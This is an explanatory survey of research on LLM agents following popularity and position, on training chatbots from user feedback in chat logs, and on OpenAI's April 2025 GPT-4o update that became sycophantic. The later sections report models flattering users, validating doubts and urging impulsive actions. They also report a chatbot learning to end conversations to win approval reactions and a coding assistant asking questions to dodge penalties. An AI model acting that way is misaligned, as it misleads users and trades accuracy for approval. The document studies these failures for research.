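- One independent world had 1,440 agents, who saw the titles in random order without counts.
- Eight weak-influence worlds had 720 agents each, who saw the counts but still in random order.
- Eight strong-influence worlds had 720 agents each, who saw the counts and a list sorted by them.

The researchers took a song's share of recommendations in the independent world as a measure of its own appeal to that model. They then measured how far each influence world departed from this, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

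*D* = Σ *p*(*i*) × ln(*p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*)),

where *p*(*i*) is song *i*'s share in the influence world, *q*(*i*) is its share in the independent world, and the sum runs over all the songs. A second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds of the same kind.

Suppose there are only two songs, and each gets half of the recommendations in the independent world. If the first song gets 80% in an influence world, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or about 0.19. If it gets 80% in every influence world, the unpredictability is zero, because the counts have the same effect each time. If it gets 80% in one world and 20% in another, the divergence is still 0.19 in both, but the unpredictability is 0.6, because chance decided which song won.

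Every model diverged from its own independent choices under both kinds of influence. On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as humans did under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. The eight models without reasoning diverged about two to three times as far as the five reasoning models. GPT-5 was close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

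Unpredictability was close to zero in the independent worlds and rose for every model once the agents saw counts. Average unpredictability was slightly higher for the reasoning models than for humans, and more than twice as high for the other models. Under strong influence, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than humans.

### The first 30 agents

To measure how much early choices mattered, Hashemi and colleagues correlated each song's share among the first 30 agents in a world with its share among all later agents. They compared this with the correlation between a song's popularity in the influence worlds and its share in the independent world. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

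| Population | Own appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Own appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models (average) | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models (average) | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

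In all 13 models, under strong influence, the choices of the first 30 agents (4% of a world's population) predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's own appeal did. Under weak influence, this held for every model except GPT-5. In Gemma 3 4B's strong-influence worlds, the other 96% of agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly, and that ranking had little to do with the model's preferences when it saw no counts.

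The gap between the two correlations is better evidence of whether luck decided the outcome than a high correlation with the first 30 alone. That correlation could also be high because the early agents were responding to the songs, and because copies of the same model tend to agree with each other even without counts. Under strong influence, the gap averaged 0.60 for the models without reasoning and 0.19 for the reasoning models, which is close to the human gap of 0.17.

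People differed from the models most clearly in whether they corrected themselves. The researchers split each world's choices into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the ranking from the independent world. Among humans, the later half was closer to that ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, the later half was closer in some worlds and further away in others, and the average change under strong influence was near zero. The models might still correct themselves over a longer run.

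Across the 13 models, those that scored higher on a general index of AI ability tended to be less easily influenced. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Most of the high scorers were also reasoning models, and 13 models are too few to tell whether reasoning or general ability explains the lower divergence. Resistance to influence also did not guarantee that a population would correct itself.

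The comparison with humans is rough because people listened to music and downloaded it, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People could sample as many songs as they wanted, although they averaged just under four. Letting the agents pick 12 songs instead of four reduced the divergence and unpredictability, but the main pattern remained. Each world contained copies of a single model, whereas a real market would mix several models and probably people.

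The models seem to have followed popularity even more than the comparison with people implies. In randomly ordered lists, people strongly favoured songs near the top, whereas most models chose about evenly from all 48 places. With the sorted list, people were therefore probably responding partly to position, while the models were mostly responding to the counts. Hashemi and colleagues suggest testing this with a list that puts the least popular songs first.

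### Why the log confirms the ranking

Suppose a marketplace ranks two hotels by how often agents book them. If each hotel were listed first half the time, agents would book hotel B 55% of the time. But being listed first adds 15 percentage points to either hotel's share, about the same as the effect in *A Cue's Hidden Price* when other signals were weak.

| Hotel at the top | Bookings for A | Bookings for B |
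|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 70% |

Whichever hotel starts at the top stays there, and each new booking seems to show that it deserves its rank. Starting second, B could overtake A only if agents preferred it more than 65% of the time in a balanced order. Visible booking counts would make overtaking A even harder, because B would have to overcome A's popularity as well as its position.

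Inverse propensity weighting can correct for the same problem in human clicks, but it doesn't carry over to agents. An agent that receives the whole list sees every option, so all the weights are equal and the correction changes nothing. The remaining bias resembles the trust bias of human searchers. If an agent pays for the first offer before the others arrive, no weighting can recover which one it would have chosen if it had seen them all.

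Agents' choices are also less independent than people's. Baig and colleagues gave eleven of their models the same lists of hotels five times each, and eight of the models chose the same hotel every time. A thousand bookings from identical requests to such a model all reflect a single judgment, so if that judgment is wrong, collecting more bookings won't average out the error.

The loop can also form when agents search for documents. *ITER* (2026) and *Navigation-Informed Embeddings* (2026) both train a retriever, the program that finds candidate documents, on what agents did with earlier search results. The second paper argues that agents leave clearer evidence than people do. A person may never have seen a result they skipped, but a document in an agent's search history did reach the agent and evidently wasn't enough to end the search. This is an advantage, but an agent that stops at the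 first adequate document never finds out whether the next one was better, so the retriever learns to put the adequate document first again.

*ITER* has two features that weaken this loop. Its training data came from an agent working with four different retrievers, so the agent didn't always choose from the same candidates. It also kept only the 20,893 of 40,000 searches that ended in a correct answer. That removes many bad examples, although a correct answer doesn't show that the agent used the best document available.

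Models can also learn position bias unintentionally from their training data. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied rerankers, which are models that improve the order of a retriever's results. In a common training set, most of the relevant passages are near the top because an earlier retriever put them there. A reranker can learn from this that early passages tend to be relevant, and those they tested did worse when the relevant passage came late.

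*Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) gives similar evidence about positions within a document. Retrievers trained on documents with the answer near the beginning came to favour early passages, and those trained on documents with the answer near the end shifted towards late ones. Training on an even mixture of answer positions reduced the bias and gave the best average results.

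### Shuffling the options

The simplest fix is to show the options in a new random order each time. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, balancing the order removed the bias towards the first option from the combined results. Shuffling stops any option in the log from benefiting from its position more often than another, but it doesn't improve individual choices. A model that always picks the first hotel will pick a random one after a shuffle, so its bias becomes noise and the customer may still get a poor one.

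Shuffling also discards any useful information in the original order. Qiao and colleagues found that shuffling retrieved passages lowered one reranker's average score on a standard measure of ranking quality from 51.6 to 49.8. They then trained a similar model on lists that placed each passage in many different positions, and gave less weight to moves between positions that a reranker already made too often. This model scored 52.4 with the original order and 52.0 after shuffling. But it did worse than other rerankers when the relevant passage was already among the first three, presumably because the others used position as a clue, which was correct in those cases.

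Shuffling a list does not remove biases unrelated to position. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) rotated search results through every place in the list and found that 12 agent models still favoured particular websites. They examined pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where the agent selected exactly one item. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, agents typically selected the worse one 68% of the time, compared with 2% when the sites were reversed. The researchers warn that these preferences could become stronger if the agents' selections feed back into training. Hiding the source weakened the preference, as did training on pairs in which each site had the better item equally often.

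### Asking in several orders

A system can also show a model the same options in several orders and combine its answers. With two options, the system can reject any choice the model doesn't make in both orders. If a model always picks the first option, its two answers will always conflict, so the system can discard them instead of recording them as preferences.

*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) compares several ways of combining answers for longer lists. The researchers gave three small models the same candidates in 20 random orders and checked how well the resulting rankings agreed. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 3B ranking 25 films. The third column converts the paper's measure of agreement into the share of film pairs that two rankings put in the same order, which would be 50% by chance. A hit means the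 top five included a film from the user's later history.

| Method | Runs of the model per list | Pairs in the same order | Hits in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 1 | 82% | 55.6% |
| Combine three shuffled orders | 3 | 87% | 54.8% |
| Pick the best film, reshuffle the rest and repeat | 25 | 91% | 56.3% |
| Correct for measured position bias | up to 10, plus calibration | 56% | 59.2% |

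Repeated picking gave the most stable rankings but took 25 times as many runs as asking once. The fourth method estimates the model's bias towards each position in advance, then corrects its choices for that bias. It gave films from different starting places a more equal chance of reaching the top five, and it found the most hits. But its rankings changed almost completely when the films were listed in a different order. Giving every position an equal chance is therefore not enough to make a model's rankings consistent, and consistent rankings aren't necessarily the most useful.

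### Hiding the counts

The Music Lab experiment suggests that shuffling is a weak guard-rail if agents can still see what is popular. In the weak-influence worlds, every agent saw popularity counts and a new random order, yet the first 30 agents' choices still predicted the results better than the songs' appeal did in 12 of 13 models. Sorting by popularity made the problem worse in most models, but the counts alone were enough to start it. In the independent worlds, which had no counts, two halves of the population gave nearly the same results.

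Hiding counts can remove useful information. In the hotel study by Baig and colleagues, a high rating had more influence when it came from more reviews. This is reasonable, since a rating averaged over 2,100 reviews is more reliable than one averaged over 45. A platform could keep some of this information by counting only choices that agents or people made without seeing earlier counts. That would prevent early luck from compounding, but it wouldn't correct a preference that all copies of a model share.

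### Collecting every offer first

Shuffling can't fix the first-offer effect, because the agent has only one offer to consider. Instead, the agent could wait until every business has replied or a deadline has passed, and then compare the offers side by side. The hotel studies suggest this would help, since most recent models chose nearly evenly across positions when they saw all the options at once. But those were different experiments, and Bansal and colleagues didn't test a waiting rule in their marketplace.

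Training may also teach agents to try more options before choosing one. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes an agent selling an item to one of three buyers, who all opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, the agent bargained only with the highest bidder, who could pay at most $25.40, and never approached another buyer with a budget of $40.11. After training, it tried its list price of $34.99 on all three buyers before choosing one. This single example illustrates the change in behaviour but doesn't show how common it is.

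Waiting works only if the agent has contacted the right businesses and can handle the replies. Most models in the marketplace contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but models that contacted more businesses didn't generally get better results for customers.

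## Reading approval and complaint out of chat logs

A chatbot user's next message often shows what they thought of the last reply, so developers can have a language model search stored chats for these reactions and turn them into training data. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) helped popularise the approach.

### From chats to training data

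They sorted feedback into five kinds and counted each kind by hand in 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. They found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of the conversations.

| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
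| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Approves or says thanks | "Thank you!" | 9 |

To label far more chats than people could read, the researchers gave a language model these five definitions and asked it to copy out and label every passage of feedback. It found 58 of the 101 cases but also flagged 76 passages the researchers hadn't counted. Some of those were debatable. For example, one user asked a chatbot how it worked and then whether they could make it on their own computer, which could be a request for missing detail or a new question. Without the definitions, the model flagged 693 passages, and none matched the cases the researchers had counted.

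Running the labeller over the whole collection produced nearly 174,000 examples, with about 15 complaints for every piece of praise. The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on the praised replies. A human evaluator preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to the original models' answers 69% to 82% of the time. Most of that gain probably came from training on chats of any kind. With GPT-4 as the judge, the largest model won 78% of comparisons after training on praised replies and 75% after training on random ones.

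### "No, I meant the other one"

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Tate gallery in London opens. London has two, Tate Britain and Tate Modern. The chatbot gives the hours for Tate Britain, and the user writes, "no, I meant the other one."

| Reading | What happened | What the system should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The user had mentioned Tate Modern earlier in the chat | Use what the user has already said |
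| Unclear question | The user had given no hint which gallery they meant | Ask which one, or give both |
| Change of mind | The user wanted Tate Britain, then saw that its hours didn't suit them | Nothing, because the answer was right |

In every case, the five-way scheme labels this message as an error with a correction. A system that trains on the label will become less likely to give the Tate Britain answer. If the user had already mentioned Tate Modern, that is roughly the right change. If the question was unclear, the system starts to treat every such question as being about Tate Modern, and the next person who wants Tate Britain gets the wrong hours. If the user changed their mind, the system learns to avoid a correct answer.

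### Users who say nothing

The person asking about the Tate might also close the window after the first reply. They may have got what they needed, or given up and looked elsewhere. About two-thirds of the chats in LMSYS-Chat-1M contain only one user message, so the 2024 study had to leave them out.

Leaving out silent users can give a misleading picture of how well a chatbot works. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 2% of them say thanks, while 30% of the 200 dissatisfied users complain. The log then contains 16 thanks and 60 complaints, so the chatbot seems to have failed about 79% of users when it failed only 20%. Of the 924 silent users, 784 were satisfied, but the developer can't tell that from the log.

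Some systems treat silence as feedback anyway. *TRACE* (2026), which looks for failures in conversations with AI agents, treats an abrupt end to a session as a high-confidence sign of dissatisfaction. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Its 12 participants used a chatbot to plan their days and left its last message unanswered in 109 of 336 conversations. Some may not have been paying attention, and others may have meant to answer but found that the chatbot had already changed the subject.

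Sudden changes of subject are just as hard to interpret. *TRACE* treats them as a hint that the user gave up. The training method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* treats them as neutral or mildly positive. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which studied programmers' chats with an AI assistant, had its labellers mark them "Cannot Judge". This loses some data but is the safest of the three choices, because it doesn't guess the user's opinion.

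Developers could also collect signals from users who write nothing. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid online workers as they read chatbot replies. Adding this data raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting which reply a person preferred from 55% to 64%. The model was still wrong more than a third of the time, and the method requires tracking people's eyes through their webcams.

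### Feedback in two sets of logs

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in each of 74 chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. The LMSYS chats come from a website where people compare language models, while WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. The table shows how many messages contained feedback.

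| Position of the user's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Complaints were common in later messages and praise was rare. These rates are probably too high for chats in general, because the LMSYS chats were ones in which the 2024 study had already found feedback. The WildChat sample is also small. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the messages in more than a million WildChat conversations. They classed about 45% of follow-up messages as repeating or refining the request, criticising the reply or praising it, and under 2% as praise.

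Liu and colleagues also checked whether users' reactions depended on the quality of their prompts. They scored prompts on seven criteria, including specificity, complexity and real-world use, and averaged the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Prompts | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Followed by a complaint | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Followed by praise | 0.18 | 0.33 |

In LMSYS, complaints tended to follow weaker prompts, so some may reflect a weak prompt more than a bad answer. Praise followed the weakest prompts of all. Many of these were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and the users praised it for complying. Training on that praise would reward the behaviour that developers try to prevent. In WildChat, prompts followed by praise scored slightly higher than random ones, but only because they were more creative. They were less specific.

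### Training on complaints

Because of these problems with praise, Liu and colleagues focused on complaints. They took chats in which a labelling model had found a complaint and asked a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write a better reply. In one version they gave it only the user's request, and in the other they also gave it the original reply and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, using 20,000 chats with new replies in each run.

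They tested the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions written for the purpose, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from real users, taken from WildBench. GPT-4 graded the answers to both.

| Chats and model | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
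| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised the MT-Bench score in three of the four comparisons and lowered the WildBench score in all four. On WildBench, the Vicuna models trained with complaints did worse than the original Vicuna, which scored 26.0. Picking out chats with complaints didn't help on WildBench either, since models trained on new replies to random requests scored at least as well.

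One possible explanation is that WildBench's requests are already clear. Suppose a user asks for a plot, then for a label on the y-axis. The new reply includes the label, so the training example pairs the original request, which didn't include a label, with a plot that has one. This may help when a request is short and vague. But a model trained on thousands of such examples may start adding things users didn't request when it should be following detailed instructions.

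Labelling errors may also have weakened the results. In a test on the fully labelled chats, the labelling model found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was actually feedback. When it also had to separate praise from complaints, only 30% of the messages it marked as complaints were complaints. The training sets may therefore have contained many ordinary follow-up questions.

### The 2026 reply

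In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued that earlier evaluations had hidden the value of complaints. In the experiments described earlier, their models fixed more problems when given the complaint. The researchers had taken a strong model's replies to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and made four faulty versions of each, for example by naming the wrong software library or reversing a condition. They added 1,000 cases from real chats, keeping only complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question.

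A judge then compared two revisions of each reply, one made with the complaint and one without. The judge couldn't see the complaint, and it often preferred the revision that had fixed less. The table shows its choices between a large model's revisions.

| Cases | Preferred the revision made with the complaint | Preferred the one made without | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All planted errors | 27% | 38% | 35% |
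| Planted errors fixed only with the complaint | 55% | 39% | 6% |
| All real complaints | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| Real complaints resolved only with the complaint | 34% | 63% | 3% |

The judge could reasonably prefer either revision when both fixed the problem, but when only one did, it often failed to prefer that one. It could generally detect the planted errors, since it preferred the original reply to the faulty one at least 96% of the time when little else differed. But the revisions made without a complaint changed the style more, and these changes seem to have led the judge to overlook the remaining error.

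The judge did better with a smaller model's revisions, choosing correctly in 81% of the cases where the planted error was fixed only with the complaint's help. The judge was much more capable than that model, so it could often easily detect errors that the smaller model missed. This suggests that a judge is least reliable on the errors that similar models can't find unaided, which are the ones where a user's complaint adds most.

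### Whether the two results conflict

The two papers mostly measure different things. The 2025 study by Liu and colleagues tested whether training on complaints improves a model's answers to other people's questions. Without training any models, the 2026 paper tested whether a complaint helps to fix the reply it is about. For example, the user who wanted a labelled plot got a better plot by asking, even if the next user wouldn't want the label. Unlike the 2025 study, the 2026 paper also left out personal complaints.

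The fix rates for real chats also overstate the value of complaints, because a revision counted as successful if it did what the user asked for in the complaint. This favored the model that had read the complaint.

The papers disagree about how to interpret side-by-side comparisons. Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare GPT-4o-mini's two replies to the LMSYS requests. It preferred the reply written with the complaint 48% of the time when it was given the complaint and 19% when it wasn't. They concluded that the content of complaints doesn't always help. Given the 2026 results, it seems at least as likely that the reward model missed some real corrections.

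That criticism is less convincing for the training results. GPT-4 graded both MT-Bench and WildBench with the same instructions, so a general bias against models trained on complaints should have lowered both scores, but the MT-Bench scores mostly rose. The bias could be stronger on WildBench because its questions are harder to judge. Settling this would require training on complaints that apply to everyone, then checking for specific errors instead of asking a judge which answer is better.

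### Using what the complaint says

Liu and colleagues also trained models only on whether the feedback was positive or negative, making praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely. This scored lower than training on the new replies in nearly every test, though those replies had the advantage of coming from a stronger model. In a cleaner comparison in the 2026 paper, complaints that only called the reply wrong produced about a third as much improvement as complaints that explained how to fix it.

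*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* uses the content of a complaint without writing a new reply. The method compares how likely the model finds each word of its old reply before and after reading the user's next message:

score = ln( P(word | chat, next message) / P(word | chat) ).

Suppose the model wrote "Hey" at the start of a work email, where it gave the word a probability of 40%. The user asks for a more formal tone, and given that message, the probability falls to 4%. The score is ln(0.1), or about −2.3, so training makes "Hey" less likely in such emails. If the user had instead asked for 27 times 4, the probability would have barely changed and the score would be close to zero. The method therefore ignores most irrelevant messages, but it still relies on the model to interpret relevant ones correctly. In the Tate example, it would probably penalise the hours for Tate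 Britain even if the user had only changed their mind.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each follow-up message into parts and compare every part with the original request. A factual correction counts as a requirement, because any good answer must be accurate. A request for a kitchen analogy counts as optional, and a request for an unrelated poem gives no information about the earlier reply. In real chats, about 19% of the parts were requirements, 43% were optional and 38% gave no reliable lesson.

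The researchers let only the requirements change the model's default behaviour. A separate add-on decides whether an optional improvement would suit each new reply. When they let optional requests change the default behaviour too, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.7% to 67.6%. When they didn't also train the add-on on replies it should leave alone, the score fell to 57.6%.

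Even so, the complete method raised this model's win rate on new requests from real chats by only about one percentage point. It did better in tests with simulated users, whose feedback was fully usable in 97% of tasks, compared with 50% for real users. Results from simulated complaints may therefore be too optimistic.

### Filtering the examples

Jin and colleagues had a small Llama model rewrite its replies in response to users' complaints, then used preference tuning to favour the rewrites over the originals. They discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original and applied a second filter for overall quality. Performance rose by 23.4 points on real users' requests and 17.7 on standard benchmarks with the filters, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 without them.

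The researchers blame the difference on noise in the logs, including weak prompts, harmful feedback and complaints that contradict the user's earlier request. They removed the filters together, so the result doesn't show how much of the problem came from weak prompts. The result may help explain why Liu and colleagues, who used no such filter, had mixed success. However, a reward model used as a filter may also throw away corrections it can't recognise. The judge in the 2026 paper often failed to recognise them.

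Filtering matters less for some methods. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 chats selected for their feedback and, separately, on 14,000 random ones. Training on the selected chats raised its score on a general test of response quality from 49.3 to 51.9 and its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts from 14.0 to 15.5. Training on the random chats raised the first score to 50.7 and lowered the second to 13.4.

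### Asking the user

No filter can tell whether the person asking about the Tate had changed their mind, but the chatbot can ask. It could also have asked which gallery they meant before answering. A question costs the user time, so it is worthwhile only if

P(wrong guess) × cost of a wrong answer > cost of the question.

Suppose 70% of people who ask a chatbot about the Tate mean Tate Modern, a wrong answer wastes 60 seconds of the user's time, and answering a clarifying question takes 10. Guessing Tate Modern wastes 0.3 × 60 = 18 seconds on average, so the chatbot should ask. If 90% meant Tate Modern, guessing would waste only 6 seconds, so the chatbot should answer straight away. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI assistants. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tests whether models can be trained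 to ask only when the answer would narrow down the possibilities.

Models usually ask too few clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that they can recognise a question as ambiguous and still answer it without asking for clarification, and that giving them retrieved documents makes them even less likely to ask. Ordinary ratings may encourage this, since users rate a clarifying question before it has helped them. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) instead judged each question by the answer the model gave after the user replied. This taught models to ask more selectively and improved their answers. Training can also make models ask too much. One coding assistant learned to ask questions to avoid a penalty for bad edits.

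These studies mainly concern questions about what the user wants. Asking why a user complained may not help the user. After "no, I meant the other one", the chatbot can give the hours for Tate Modern without asking anything. Only the developer needs to know whether the first answer was a mistake, so the developer could ask in a small random share of chats and use the responses to estimate how often such messages are real complaints, much as search engines swap a few results to measure position bias. The responses would also need checking, since *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) points out that users' replies can be vague, contradictory or wrong.

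## The ChatGPT update that learned to flatter

A thumbs-up is easier to interpret than a message like "no, I meant the other one", but it shows only that the user liked a reply. In April 2025, OpenAI added these ratings to the reward used to train GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The resulting version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. When one user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, it replied that the idea "has potential". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users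 lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported this exchange as part of a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. This was a quick way to reduce the flattery without changing the model. On Monday 28 April, the company began restoring the previous version, taking about 24 hours to avoid causing new faults. Fortune reported that free users got the old version back before paying users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first, shorter account.

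### An additional reward signal

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and popular with users, and the weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but says they can favour agreeable replies. It believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It didn't explain what the primary signal measured.

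OpenAI called this explanation an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company thought they might have caused the problem together. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries said more definitely that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI's two accounts don't give how much weight each training signal had or compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

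Later research makes it plausible that memory contributed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models messages designed to elicit agreement with doubtful claims. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Adding past conversations also raised the rate, even when they came from a different person, whereas adding a long neutral text lowered it slightly.

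### When flattery wins

An example with invented numbers shows how the weights matter. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer points out the flaws, and a flattering one calls the plan brilliant. The primary signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.4, but the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has weight *w*, then

total reward = (1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × thumbs score.

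The honest answer earns 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.4 + 0.4*w*, so flattery wins once *w* exceeds 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

The effect on the model is more gradual. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that raises the reward while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e<sup>β*r*</sup>, where *r* is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The last column of the table assumes that the model originally flattered 20% of the time and that β is 10.

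| Weight of thumbs signal | Reward for honest answer | Reward for flattering answer | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 13% |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 55% |

Training makes flattery more common than in the original model when the weight is above 0.57. But users could notice a difference well below that point. A company that raised the weight from 0 to 0.5 would release a model that flattered 13% of the time instead of 0.5%, even though the honest answer still received a higher reward. This would fit OpenAI's description of a primary signal that had kept sycophancy down and then lost influence.

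The example can also show how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose a second change to the training makes the primary signal less strict, so that it gives the flattering answer 0.6 instead of 0.4. The flattering answer now scores higher than the honest one once the thumbs signal's weight exceeds 0.4. The honest answer still scores higher at a weight of 0.5 with the stricter primary signal, or at a weight of 0.3 with the laxer one. But if the developers combine the laxer signal with a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores 0.70 and the honest one 0.65.

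*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives an example of raising the weight on approval. The researchers trained a chatbot partly on a model that predicted when users would leave a "Love Reaction" on a message. In an A/B test of three versions, a moderate weight on this signal raised the rate of Love Reactions by 9.7% over the baseline, and a heavy weight raised it by 28%. The version with the heavy weight, which anyone judging by Love Reactions alone would have chosen, also began ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to respond warmly to a friendly goodbye.

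### How often approval rewards agreement

The invented scores are based on the assumption that users prefer flattery to honesty, which is only sometimes true. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

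They also tested a system that generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. Training on people's preferences can therefore make a model more honest where people prefer replies that correct them.

The evidence from human ratings is similarly mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three collections of human preferences. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

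| Collection | Who chose | All claims | False or unjustified claims about morals and relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because ordinary users vote on answers to their own questions. Its voters strongly favoured agreement on the moral and personal claims where it was least appropriate. OpenAI said after the rollback that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier.

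Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own questions, because those people are likely to share any misconception in the question. The AI newsletter Interconnects suggested the same cause when discussing the April update. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture but only weakly supports it, because the three collections also differ in their questions and rater instructions. If the conjecture is right, a chatbot can learn to flatter even when the ratings are sincere.

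*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to blaming approval for sycophancy. It tested three small open models at each stage of training for abandoning correct answers under pressure, echoing users' opinions, and flattering people who asked for personal advice. Before preference tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score afterwards. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points on echoing opinions, came from a stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

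These results probably don't rule out the thumbs signal as a cause of GPT-4o's flattery. Yang and colleagues studied standard training recipes for small models, whereas OpenAI added live users' ratings to a model already in service. The small models had also learned from example answers that larger, preference-tuned models wrote, so they could have picked up some of the effect of human approval that way.

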